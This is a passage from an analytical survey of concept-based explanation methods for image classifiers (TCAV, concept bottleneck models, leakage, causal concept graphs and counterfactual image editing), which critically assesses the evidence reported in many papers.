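Without the 50 exceptions, every picture has both concepts or neither, so the activations contain either u_A + u_B or neither vector. The data determine the sum of the two vectors but not how to divide it, because for any vector w, the pair u_A + w and u_B − w fits every picture equally well. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. No analysis of the same pictures can resolve it, so the researcher needs different pictures or an assumption from outside the data.

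This problem can go unnoticed with a composite concept. If a collection has no picture of a smooth-eared cat with a fluffy tail, or any other picture with an ear and something fluffy but no fluffy ear, the label "fluffy ear" applies to the same pictures as "fluffy and ear", and no one can tell the two apart by analyzing those pictures.

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) compares three networks trained on images of drawn shapes. In the first network's images, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second's, only triangles could be red, though triangles also came in other colours. In the third's, the limiting case, red and triangle occurred only together. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association in the first network and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as repeated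 estimates of a single concept's vector.

Even the small association in the second network affected the scores. For the class "striped triangles", TCAV gave high scores to stripes, triangle and red, although colour plays no part in the definition of the class. The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, and Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably didn't use red. I think the evidence is weaker than that, because perfect accuracy shows only that the network didn't need red. Red appeared only with triangles in its training pictures, so the colour could still have raised its confidence. Recolouring the triangles would show whether it did.

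### A cleaner vector for a single concept

Besides correlated concepts, noise can cause errors in a concept vector, as *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer et al., 2022) shows. A probe is trained to sort pictures, and the direction that sorts them best may differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. For example, changes in lighting might shift the activations partly along the "fluffy" direction and partly along another. A probe can then sort better by using the second direction to subtract the effect of the lighting, but its weights no longer point along the "fluffy" direction. In the paper's two-dimensional case, noise at 45 degrees to the concept can turn the probe's direction by almost 45 degrees.

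Their alternative, the pattern-based vector, measures how the activations change with the label. They prove that for a concept that is either present or absent, this vector is the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept. If lighting is unrelated to the label, it averages out of this difference.

They tested this on skin photographs, hand X-rays and drawn birds, where they could add or remove a concept and record how the activations changed. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the probe's vector was, although the probe sorted the pictures better. They also retrained networks to ignore a timestamp they had added to some melanoma pictures. In one network, using the difference of means reduced the timestamp's share of the heatmap's relevance from 0.62 to 0.26, while the best probe vector reduced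 it only to 0.54. In a second network, the share barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.28, and accuracy on clean pictures fell from 0.84 to 0.76.

The assumption that everything else is unrelated to the label is exactly what fails for "fluffy" and "ear". Pahde and colleagues count other concepts as part of the noise, but this noise doesn't average out, and the difference of means is the very calculation that produced the cosine of 0.99. An ordinary probe can even do better here. In the worked example, a least-squares probe for "fluffy" points along

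u_A/σ² + 0.9u_B/(σ² + 0.0475)

where 0.0475 is the variance of the "ear" label among fluffy pictures. If the random variation is a tenth of the length of u_A, the probe is about 9 degrees from u_A, while the difference of means is 42 degrees away. If the variation is as large as u_A itself, the probe is about 41 degrees away and has lost its advantage. Pahde and colleagues leave the separation of correlated concepts to future work.

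### Pushing the vectors apart

Several of the same researchers addressed that problem in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025). They trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA and computed a difference-of-means vector for each of the dataset's 40 labelled attributes. The vectors formed two groups, one for attributes common in pictures of men and one for those common in pictures of women. "Beard" and "necktie", which often occur together, had similar vectors.

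This matters when someone uses the vectors to edit pictures. Erogullari and colleagues used a generative model that encodes a face and redraws it, and they added the "necktie" vector to the encoding. The redrawn faces had neckties, but some also gained moustaches and eyeglasses.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the calculation of the vectors:

total loss = loss for fitting the concepts + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

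Each row of C is one concept vector, so CCᵀ contains the cosines between all pairs. The penalty is zero when every pair of vectors is perpendicular, and α sets the penalty's weight relative to fitting the labels. Erogullari and colleagues tried values of α from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰. Between about 10⁻⁴ and 1, the vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular and still classified the images as accurately as before or slightly better. At larger values, accuracy dropped sharply. The effect also varied by concept. In one network, accuracy rose most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young".

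With the new "necktie" vector, the generative model added neckties with much less effect on the rest of the face. In a second, more controlled test, the researchers put a timestamp on 40 per cent of the blond pictures and 0.5 per cent of the others, so that a network would learn to use it. They also added a white box to half of the pictures with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Subtracting the original timestamp vector from the activations helped slightly on pictures with timestamps, but accuracy on clean pictures fell significantly. With the perpendicular vector, the network did well on both kinds of picture.

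These two tests are better evidence than the measurements of angle and sorting, which could both be excellent even if the method had completely failed to separate the concepts. If beards and neckties always occurred together, the penalty would still make their vectors perpendicular. Each vector could stay within 45 degrees of the shared direction and keep sorting the pictures well, but nothing would make one vector represent beards and the other neckties.

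In the worked example, the remedy turns the two estimated vectors away from each other by equal amounts until they are at right angles, which gives exactly u_A and u_B. This works because u_A and u_B were perpendicular to begin with. If the network's own directions had been 60 degrees apart, the same procedure would have left each vector 15 degrees off.

### What if the network treats the two concepts as one?

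We have little reason to expect a network's concept directions to be perpendicular. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) call this "rather unlikely in practice" in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, their study of when concept directions can be recovered without labels.

Networks may even benefit from representing correlated concepts with overlapping directions. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages and then restore them. The networks had far fewer dimensions than the 10,000 possible words, so the words had to share directions. They found that the resulting interference can help when words are correlated, although it is usually seen as something to minimise. The presence of "December" is evidence for "Christmas", so overlapping directions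 let one word contribute to restoring the other. Related words clustered together when the compression was strong or when training favoured small weights. In a smaller test with 12 features, the directions became perpendicular once the network had room for all 12.

These networks were small and worked on text, so the finding may not carry over to image classifiers, but it does show that two vectors can be similar for different reasons. The concepts may be correlated in the researcher's pictures even though the network represents them separately, or the network itself may use overlapping directions for them. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) argues that when the network's directions overlap, treating features as independent directions loses information about how they are related.

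A balanced set of pictures can show which case applies, which a cosine of 0.99 alone cannot. With equal numbers in all four cells of the table, half of the fluffy pictures and half of the others show an ear, so the ear cancels out of the difference of means. Any similarity that remains comes from the network. If the vectors for "beard" and "necktie" still coincide, the layer has one direction for both, and an explanation that credits them separately describes a distinction the network doesn't make in that layer. A perpendicular "necktie" vector may still be useful for editing pictures, but in that case it is something the researcher constructed.

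Algorithms that find concepts themselves have the same problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) report in *Feature Hedging* that sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions, merge correlated features when they have fewer directions than there are features. Leemann and colleagues prove that concepts can be recovered despite correlations if each one affects different pixels, as a bird's wings and head do. When they applied this to one model with correlated floor and background colours, the score for how well the directions matched the true concepts rose from 0.50 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. Fluffiness and ears don't meet this condition because they share pixels. Leemann and colleagues also give a weaker condition, which lets concepts share pixels if they change them in perpendicular ways. Using it, they recovered the colour, width and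 position of a single drawn bar, but it needs a further technical condition and was harder to use on realistic pictures.

### Using the class labels to remove the background

In *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, Bahadori and Heckerman (2020) look for a solution outside the activations. They work mainly with concept bottleneck models, though they say the method also applies to TCAV. They worry that a hidden factor, such as the background or the light, affects both the picture and the concept labels that people give it. In one photograph of a pelagic cormorant, coloured reflections led an annotator to record a green back with full confidence, although the species average for a green back was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

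Their causal graph starts with the class, here the bird's species. The species determines the true concepts, and these help to determine the picture. The hidden factor u affects the picture and the recorded concepts, so that

recorded concept = true concept + effect of u

The species can also affect the picture directly, so the list of concepts need not be complete. The method depends on u being independent of the species. If it is, averaging the recorded concept over all pictures of a species leaves the species' own value plus a constant. The species is then an instrument, the economists' term for a variable related to the cause of interest but not to the confounder. Bahadori and Heckerman replace each picture's recorded concepts with the averages for its species, train a network to predict those averages from the picture, and predict the species from the network's output.

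They tested this on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 312 concepts. The average rank correlation between concepts predicted from the picture and concepts predicted from the species rose from 0.406 to 0.508. The right species was among the model's top five guesses for 49.3 per cent of pictures, up from 39.5 per cent. The new model predicted 0.11 for the cormorant's back.

Both improvements follow partly from the method itself. Training a network to predict species averages should make its predictions agree better with those averages, and concepts that encode the species more directly should make the species easier to guess. Averaging also removes real differences within a species, such as those between males and females. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because photographers tend to find cormorants near water.

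The averaging can make concepts that occur together even harder to separate. If the only fluffy animals without visible ears are a few odd cats, replacing their labels with the average for cats removes the exceptions that a regression needs to distinguish the two concepts. Bahadori and Heckerman say their work addresses a different problem from that of Goyal and colleagues, who deal with correlations among the concepts themselves.

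### Dividing up what the concepts share

ICON, the method from Rane and colleagues that assigned almost no importance to the microscope rim, addresses correlations among concepts. It first finds a combination of the labelled concepts and the outcome, and a combination of one layer's activations, that vary together as strongly as possible. It removes both and repeats the search on what is left. It then ranks the concepts in each combination by weight. ICON credits the top concept with everything it can explain, and each later concept only with what it adds. It also reports the share of the layer's variation that no concept explains.

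Rane and colleagues tested ICON on simulated pictures with 100 concepts, of which only 15 affected the image. They found each concept's true importance by intervening in the simulation, and compared methods on 90 trained networks, using 500 pictures and 30 concepts for each. On a scale from 0 (exact) to 1, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 in the two layers before the output, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternatives. At the output itself, a standard regression measure did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the measured importance of irrelevant concepts grew 8 to 12 times with probes, but by at most a fifth with ICON.

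ICON also did well on a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60 per cent accuracy. It attributed the network's output mainly to the person's sex, whereas a probe also pointed to several health measures. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3 per cent, close to chance. This is good support for ICON's attribution, because retraining is a different kind of test from the decomposition.

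Rane and colleagues acknowledge that giving shared variation to the stronger concept is a convention, since the data can't show which concept it belongs to. The convention suits their simulation, where the concepts that affected the image were all independent of one another, so any concept correlated with a relevant one was itself irrelevant. In the worked example, however, both concepts are real and the network represents them equally. Given only those two concepts and no noise, ICON would attribute about 90 per cent of the variation to one and about 5 per cent to the other, and chance differences in the sample would determine which got the larger share.

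If the list includes "fluffy", "ear" and "fluffy ear", the same rule could assign most of the importance to "fluffy ear". "Fluffy" and "ear" would then look unimportant, even in a network that computes "fluffy ear" from them.

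## Do explanations become causal when a model must predict through its concepts?

The methods so far start from a finished network and try to work out afterwards how much it relied on "fluffy" or "ear". Concept bottleneck models avoid this guesswork, because they compute their answers from named concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divide such a model into two parts. The first turns an image x into a list of concept values, ĉ, and the second computes the answer, ŷ, from that list:

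ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Koh and colleagues build a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept, and training each unit to match human labels for its concept.

They tried this on knee X-rays, where the model grades arthritis from ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on the bird photographs that Bahadori and Heckerman later used, with 112 concepts. The restricted models were about as accurate as ordinary networks. On the knees, the best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, slightly better than the ordinary network's 0.441. On the birds, the best one misidentified the species in 19.9 per cent of photographs, against 17.5 per cent for the ordinary network.

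Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist correcting the model's mistakes by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

### The case for the bottleneck

In a bottleneck model, the only route from the image to the predicted species runs through the concept units. Overwriting one of them is therefore a true intervention on the model, and anyone can compute its effect exactly by rerunning the second part, which predicts the species from the concepts, without having to estimate a concept vector or risk an imperfect erasure. A network that predicts the concepts and the species side by side from the same image may also predict the concepts very well, but overwriting its concept outputs can't change the species, because the species prediction doesn't depend on them.

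This also holds when concepts are correlated. If "fluffy" and "ear" always occur together in the photographs, a user can still set one to 1 and the other to 0. The result is a causal fact about the model, but it may be arbitrary because the second part was never trained on that combination.

Koh and colleagues intervene on the model's value for a concept and make no claim about the concept in reality. Swelling might accompany arthritis without causing it, but the model could still use swelling to predict the grade, and correcting a wrong value for swelling could improve the prediction. Correcting a concept's value tests only the second part of the model, whereas editing the picture, the other kind of intervention in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), tests both parts.

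### Does the "black bill" unit respond to the bill?

Even in a model that must predict through its concepts, a unit named "black bill" may not respond to bills. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) tested this in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* by editing a photograph of a bird. When they removed the bill, the network still predicted with high confidence that the bill was black, shorter than the head and "all-purpose" in shape. Two of those three outputs stayed high even when they removed the whole head.

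That is a single photograph, but the result is unsurprising given how Koh and colleagues prepared the labels. To remove labelling mistakes, they took a majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". A photograph keeps its species' labels even when a branch hides the bill. A network can get such labels right by recognising the species first and then predicting that species' concepts. The model would then predict a black bill because it had already recognised a crow, and use that prediction to identify the bird as a crow, so the explanation would reverse the actual order.

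Heidemann and colleagues have stronger evidence from computer-generated scenes, where they could remove a shape from every test picture. They trained networks to detect six shapes and varied how often two of them, a ring and a faceted ball, appeared together. They then tested the networks on scenes where the two shapes varied independently. Accuracy stayed the same for the ring but dropped for the ball once the correlation in training reached about 0.9. When the shapes always appeared together in training, the networks scored 99.5 per cent on the ring and 43.1 per cent on the ball. They had apparently learned to detect the ring and used it to predict both shapes. With cubes and spheres, the networks partly learned each shape, scoring 66.1 and 78.4 per cent.

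An ordinary test set has the same correlations as the training pictures, so it doesn't reveal the problem. Removing the ball from the scenes did. Giving more weight in training to scenes with only one of the two shapes helped somewhat, raising accuracy for the ball from 71.9 to 80.6 per cent at a correlation of 0.94. Such scenes are exceptions to the correlation, and a regression needs the same kind of exception to tell two concept vectors apart.

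Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, ran a broader test on real photographs. In photographs of birds, they covered the part that a concept describes and measured how much the concept's output changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then repeated this with parts that belong to other concepts. The average change was 0.113 for the relevant part and 0.107 for irrelevant ones. In everyday scenes, where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons, the averages were 0.144 and 0.095.

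The first bird figure isn't strong evidence against the model by itself, because any one bird lacks most of the 112 concepts, and covering a tail that isn't red shouldn't change the "red tail" unit. The second figure is a bigger problem because it should be close to zero. A black patch is unusual in a photograph and could disturb any network, but Raman and colleagues got similar results when they filled the covered area with an average colour. They also tried a newer design that represents the model's uncertainty about each concept. On the birds it gave 0.008 and 0.007, so its outputs barely responded to relevant or irrelevant patches.

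Correlation may not be the whole explanation. In one experiment, Raman and colleagues drew pictures in which the shape on the left gave no information about the shape on the right. They searched for the change outside a shape's own region that would most disturb its concept output. In the deepest networks, such changes could move the output across almost its whole range. Many image networks can be fooled by changes designed for that purpose, so this test shows what can influence a concept output but gives little evidence of what does so in normal pictures.

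A different experiment is more favourable to the bottleneck. Koh and colleagues pasted each species of bird onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The bottleneck models misidentified about 48 to 50 per cent of the birds, compared with 63 per cent for an ordinary network. Several species share each concept, so a concept such as "black wings" is less reliably paired with one background than a species is. But the bottleneck models got about 7 per cent of the concepts wrong, roughly twice as many as on the original photographs, which suggests that the background still influenced some of the units.

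### Leakage through the concept values

Even a unit that responds to the right thing can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose the "fluffy" unit gives about 0.9 for cats, 0.7 for dogs and 0.1 for smooth animals. With a cut-off at 0.5, it separates fluffy animals from smooth ones perfectly. But the second part of the model can still tell cats from dogs by whether the value is nearer to 0.9 or 0.7, and a user who reads "fluffy" in the explanation won't know this. Researchers call this leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish leaked information about the answer from leaked information about other concepts.

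Leakage helps a model most when the list of concepts is too short for the task. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *What's in the Bottle?* that the missing information then either gets lost, which lowers accuracy, or leaks through the concepts.

How much can leak depends on the training. Koh and colleagues compared three schemes. In the independent scheme, the second part learns from the true labels. These were simply 0 or 1 for the birds, so it has no chance to learn what the difference between 0.7 and 0.9 means. In the sequential scheme, it learns from the first part's predictions. In the joint scheme, both parts learn together by minimising

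total loss = error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

When λ is small, the units can drift from their labels towards whatever helps the answer. On the birds, the joint model got 19.9 per cent of the species wrong and the independent model 24.0 per cent, and leakage may account for some of that difference. On the knees, a joint model with λ = 0.01 became slightly less accurate when the researchers replaced its predicted concepts with the true values. Its second part evidently relied on something other than the labelled concepts.

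Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 prevents this kind of leakage but can make the model less accurate. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares such "hard" bottlenecks with its own method, which penalises surplus information during training. The hard bottlenecks start out much less accurate and improve slowly over the first few corrections, but they become accurate once a user has corrected many concepts.

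*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes leakage as undermining the effect of interventions, but Parisini and colleagues argue that a model can respond well to corrections and still have leakage. In the example above, raising a cat's "fluffy" value from a mistaken 0.1 to 0.9 improves the answer whether or not the model exploits the gap between 0.7 and 0.9.

Rounding also doesn't solve the problem of the bird without a bill, because if the "black bill" unit responds to feathers, its rounded value still depends on feathers.

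### How much of the answer does each concept carry?

A bottleneck ensures that the answer comes from the concept units, but not necessarily from the ones an explanation would mention. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, try to control this with a design called CCW-Net. They keep a trained network unchanged and add a concept layer and a new final part. Each concept gets a vector whose length indicates whether the concept is present and whose direction can describe how it appears. Training pushes the vectors of absent concepts towards zero, and the final part is built so that a zero vector adds nothing to the output.

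Three additional training losses are meant to make the concepts causal. Here h(M) is the output given all the concept vectors M, h(0) is the output when every vector is zero, and h(j) is the output when every vector except concept j's is zero.

The necessity loss concerns concepts that are absent from the input. It replaces an absent concept's vector with one typical of the concept being present, and penalises any change in the output. (The name is confusing, because a necessary concept is normally one without which the answer would fail.) The sufficiency loss requires the separate contributions of the present concepts to add up to the correct answer, Y:

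h(0) + Σ over present concepts [h(j) − h(0)] = Y

The independence loss requires the separate contributions of all the concepts to add up to their joint effect:

h(M) − h(0) = Σ over all concepts [h(j) − h(0)]

An optional fourth loss stops a few of the present concepts from doing all the work.

For the birds, Rountree and colleagues left these losses out and compared only the architectures. They set each of the 112 concepts to absent in turn, recorded how much the output changed, and divided each change by the total. Concepts labelled present accounted for 41.6 per cent of the total change in a standard bottleneck and 91.3 per cent in CCW-Net. Both models predicted the concepts accurately, at 97.7 and 99.6 per cent. Rountree and colleagues conclude that accurate concept predictions don't guarantee that the answer depends on the concepts present.

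The standard bottleneck's 41.6 per cent is better than it looks, because on average only about 7 of the 112 concepts are present in a photograph, and an evenly spread effect would give them about 6 per cent. A present concept in the standard model has roughly eleven times the effect of an absent one. The two accuracies also differ more than they appear to, since 97.7 per cent means two or three wrong concepts per photograph, while 99.6 per cent means one wrong concept in every two photographs. These errors matter because if a model wrongly detects a crest, the crest's effect on the answer counts towards the absent concepts. CCW-Net's accuracy is probably too high as well, because the training set of its underlying network included about 80 per cent of the test photographs.

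### Can a missing crest be a reason?

The measure also assumes that absent concepts should have no effect, but sometimes they should. If two species look the same except that one has a crest, a birdwatcher who sees no crest has good reason to name the species without one.

The bird test can't detect this reason. Setting the crest to absent changes nothing when the model already has it at zero, so the test gives the crest no share of the effect, however much the answer depends on its absence. Finding that dependence would require setting the crest to present and seeing whether the answer changes.

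The result also depends on the concept's wording. Suppose the model's score for the crestless species is 2 − 2 × crest. A crestless bird scores 2, and setting "crest" to 0 leaves the score at 2. If we replace "crest" with "smooth head", which equals 1 − crest, the score becomes 2 × smooth head, and setting "smooth head" to 0 reduces it from 2 to 0. The rewording doesn't change the model's score for any photograph, but it changes the concept's measured effect on this bird's score from zero to 2.

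The standard bottleneck's other 58.4 per cent must come from absent concepts whose predicted values were above zero, since the test only lowers values to zero. Some of these values are outright mistakes, and others may be small, such as 0.03, and spread over about 105 units. This is a flaw if the explanation includes only the concepts that are present, and it resembles leakage. CCW-Net is designed to keep the vectors of absent concepts close to zero, so its 91.3 per cent mostly confirms that the design works.

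The necessity loss has a more serious problem with the crest. It penalizes the model if inserting a crest into a photograph of the crestless species changes the answer. But the concept vectors would then match those of the crested species, for which the model must give the other answer. If the vectors are identical, no model can meet both requirements. Rountree and colleagues didn't train their bird models with this loss, so the conflict never arose.

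### Following another aircraft

They did use the losses for a simulated aircraft that follows another one. The model outputs pitch and roll commands and has four concepts: the nose points ahead of the other aircraft ("lead pursuit") or behind it ("lag pursuit"), and the aircraft climbs or dives. Exactly one concept from each pair is present at any time. Inserting an absent concept here produces a combination that never occurs in flight, such as climbing and diving at once, so the necessity loss doesn't contradict any real example.

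Rountree and colleagues paired similar situations that differed in one concept, such as a climb and a dive, then swapped their concept vectors and measured how much each swap changed the commands. They did the same for a car-racing game with three concepts: left, right and straight. The table shows the share of the effect due to the concepts that were present, with 95 per cent intervals. CW-Net is an earlier model that uses a single number for each concept.

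| Model | Aircraft | Car racing |
|---|---|---|
| CCW-Net with causal losses | 94.5% ± 2.2 | 89.8% ± 2.5 |
| CCW-Net without them | 88.1% ± 4.3 | 87.5% ± 4.9 |
| CW-Net | 50.0% ± 6.2 | 33.1% ± 1.6 |
| Even spread | 50% | 33.3% |

Most of the improvement over CW-Net comes from the architecture. The causal losses add a few points at most, and the intervals with and without them overlap.

The aircraft figures also measure how far a concept's vector moves the commands when a different concept changes, which is narrower than the share of the answer that each concept explains. If the aircraft switches from a climb to a dive while its nose stays ahead of its target, the share for "lead pursuit" reflects how far the "lead pursuit" vector moved the commands during that switch. A high total for the present concepts shows that the absent ones had little effect. But the total would also rise if the "lead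 pursuit" vector carried information about climbing, so the measure would count leakage as a success.

The best evidence for the causal losses comes from a placebo, an extra concept that Rountree and colleagues added to the aircraft model and that should have had no effect. Without the losses, 98.2 per cent of the measured effect went through the placebo. Adding them reduced that share to 28.2 per cent, and the model predicted the real concepts equally well in both cases. The losses clearly helped, but they did not eliminate the placebo's effect.

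Rountree and colleagues limit their claims to how the concept vectors affect the output. A "crest" vector that responded to red feathers could still get a perfect score.

### Arrows between concepts

A standard bottleneck might have units for "fluffy", "ear" and "fluffy ear". The model predicts each of them directly from the image, and its designers gave it no path from "fluffy" or "ear" to "fluffy ear". So if a user sets "fluffy" to 0, "fluffy ear" stays at 1.

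Some newer models add such paths by arranging the concepts in a graph. Dominici and colleagues (2025) do this in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, but De Felice and colleagues object in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* that the result captures only associations. They want the arrows to follow causes in the real world. A standard bottleneck that predicts lung cancer from "smoker" and "cough" might suggest that suppressing a cough lowers the risk of cancer.

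To build their graph, De Felice and colleagues first run an algorithm that looks for dependencies in the data and leaves the direction of an arrow open where the data can't settle it. A language model with access to relevant documents then directs or deletes the undecided arrows. The researchers put each question to it ten times and keep the most common answer. In the finished model, each concept is a weighted sum of the concepts with arrows pointing to it:

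value of concept i = Σ θᵢⱼ(x) × value of concept j

Another network chooses the weights θ separately for each image x. If a user changes "smoker", "bronchitis" now changes too, along with everything that depends on it.

De Felice and colleagues claim only to approximate the results of the true equations, not to have found the equations themselves. They consider this approximation, together with the graph, sufficient for reliable interventions. But the graph depends partly on a language model's judgement and could be wrong. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) starts from a causal graph and computes the consequences of an intervention exactly. Its answers are guaranteed to respect the graph, but they may be wrong if the graph misrepresents the world. In both cases the designers put the arrows in the model, so the arrows are not evidence that an ordinary network connects the same concepts.

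Another difficulty is that the weights come from the image. Koh and colleagues had warned that if a model has a side channel from the image to the answer, a user can't cleanly intervene on one concept, since information about it may also reach the answer through that channel. Suppose the graph has arrows from "fluffy" and "ear" to "fluffy ear". The two earlier cats, one with fluffy ears and a smooth tail and the other with smooth ears and a fluffy tail, both have "fluffy" and "ear" equal to 1, so fixed weights would give them the same sum. The model can tell them apart only if the weights differ, which means the information about where the fluff is comes from the image and bypasses both constituents. Setting "fluffy" to 0 could still lower "fluffy ear", and a user who tried it would see the composite depend on its constituents.

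## What does changing a concept in the image show?

A counterfactual image is a copy of a picture with one concept changed. If the original shows a fluffy cat and the copy shows the same cat shaved, the effect on a classifier's output f is:

effect for this picture = f(edited picture) − f(original picture)

The pose, the light and the sofa are the same in both pictures, so they can't explain the difference in the model's output. The causal concept effect is the average of such differences. The individual differences are worth keeping too, because fluff might raise the output for one cat and lower it for another, and the average would hide both effects.

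### Three ways to make the second picture

Researchers can render both pictures from a computer model of the scene. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) uses a driving simulator to produce traffic scenes that differ only in the state of one concept. Rendering gives the most control because the program also redraws the shadows and reflections, but a model may respond differently to simulated streets than to real ones.

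Cutting and pasting starts from a real photograph, as when Goyal and colleagues put objects into bathrooms. Everything outside the pasted region stays unchanged. But a pasted object has hard edges and casts no shadow, and the model may respond to these flaws.

In generative editing, a second model redraws the photograph with a requested change, such as smooth ears. *BiasEdit* (2026) finds that this preserves much more of the original than generating a new picture from a text description. Generative editing is the most practical of the three methods for removing the fluff from a cat's ear in an ordinary photograph.

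### Did the edit change only the fluff?

Any conclusion from such a pair assumes that the edit changes only the intended concept and that the edited picture still looks real to the model. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) names both assumptions as essential. If the edit also changes something else or makes the picture look odd, that may be what changed the output.

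A generator trained on pictures with correlated concepts can easily break the first assumption, as with the autoencoder that may add a car to a bicycle. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* describes the same risk for the face editor StarGAN. If "young" is the only label the generator receives, it may learn to add grey hair whenever it makes a face older. A classifier that uses only hair colour would then appear to respond to age. Giving the generator a separate "grey hair" label helps, because training then checks both attributes in every face it produces.

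This protects only the concepts on the list. If most smooth-eared cats in the training pictures are hairless breeds, an editor may add wrinkled skin when someone asks for smooth ears. The danger is greatest when the classifier learned from the same pictures, because it may have learned to rely on the wrinkles that the editor adds along with the smooth ears.

*Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) tries to train editors not to do this. A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and answers in text, compares each edited picture with its original and notes every visible difference. This check depends on how accurately the model perceives the pictures. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), vision-language models often answered from what an object usually looks like rather than how it looked in the picture, in some domains even with the original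 beside the edited version.

### How often is one change enough?

The framework uses edited pictures to estimate a probability of sufficiency. For a classifier that labels faces "young" or "old", and the concept "grey hair", this is

P(answer becomes "old" after do(grey hair = 1) | no grey hair, answer is "young")

In words, take the people without grey hair whom the classifier calls young, give them grey hair, and count how many it now calls old. Unlike the average effect, this measure counts only changes large enough to flip the answer. The results for CelebA were:

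| Change to the face | Probability that "young" becomes "old" |
|---|---|
| Add grey hair | 0.318 |
| Add glasses | 0.002 |
| Remove make-up | 0.000 |
| Make the person old | 0.972 |

Grey hair was sufficient for 58 per cent of the men and 18 per cent of the women.

The last row of the table depends on an assumed causal graph, in which age affects both grey hair and glasses. An algorithm searched the data for dependencies, and a language model chose the arrows' directions. The researchers also made age and gender independent, although the two are correlated in CelebA, because they judged that correlation to be spurious. When they make a face old, the graph determines how likely the face is to gain grey hair or glasses too.

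For one woman, the classifier still answered "young" when only her face was aged, but it answered "old" when grey hair, glasses or both were also added. Weighting these pictures by the graph gave a 0.121 probability of "old", which estimates how the classifier would have answered had she been old. Without the arrows from age to hair and glasses, the probability was 0. That figure is also correct, but for the case where she ages while her hair colour stays the same and she wears no glasses.

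A wrong arrow in the graph would therefore produce a wrong explanation even if the editor worked perfectly. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the graph can matter, though it intervened on a model's internal code for facial muscle movements and not on the image. The model was trained to base its emotion labels on the movements that a graph marks as causes. Agreement between the movements it relied on and those present in the face rose from 0.24 with a graph learned from data to 0.59 with a verified graph. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) nevertheless has a vision-language model build the graph. That model lists the concepts in a picture, infers what each one affects, and passes the changes to an editor.

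The framework also compares its results with TCAV scores for a classifier that labels faces as attractive or not. Among the faces classified as unattractive, arched eyebrows had the highest TCAV scores of the six concepts tested, 0.995 for women and 0.977 for men. But adding arched eyebrows changed the classifier's answer for only 3.4 per cent of the young women and 0.3 per cent of the young men. Removing them changed the answer for 21.4 per cent of the young men who had them.

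A concept can push the classifier's answers consistently in one direction but too weakly to flip them. This could explain why adding arched eyebrows had little effect, but not why removing them succeeded. The framework's explanation, that correlated concepts influenced the TCAV vector, is plausible, but StarGAN's image edits may also have contributed. StarGAN has only two age categories, so it makes a nearly old face younger even when the "young" label stays the same, and the classifier may be more likely to rate a younger face as attractive. The framework assumes that this effect is negligible in its examples. Running every face through StarGAN with all labels unchanged would show how many answers flip because of unintended edits alone.

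### Editing the evidence that a model cites

Vision-language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, and editing the image can test those explanations too. In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) ask a model a question about a picture and then ask it to explain its answer. A language model picks out the visual concepts in the explanation, and an image editor changes them in the picture. In one example, the explanation mentioned a racket's strings. The editor replaced them with a solid surface like a paddle's, but the model gave the same answer and still referred to the strings.

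A model can be right to give the same answer after a picture is edited. If it recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, it should still recognise the car when the headlights are gone, but its new explanation must not mention headlights. A model therefore gets a point only if both its answer and its explanation fit the edited picture. On 300 pictures of everyday scenes, traffic and spatial arrangements, six models averaged between 0.44 and 0.60 out of 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, scored highest.

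Ding and colleagues check that each edit stayed local by comparing the original and edited images pixel by pixel. An edit passes if it changes more than 10 per cent of the target region and less than 30 per cent of the rest of the image. The second limit is generous, since an edit that alters a quarter of the background could still pass. The scores also depend on the language model that picks the concepts and judges the answers. Replacing that model lowered Gemini's score from 0.60 to 0.54, while replacing the image editor changed the score by only 0.01.

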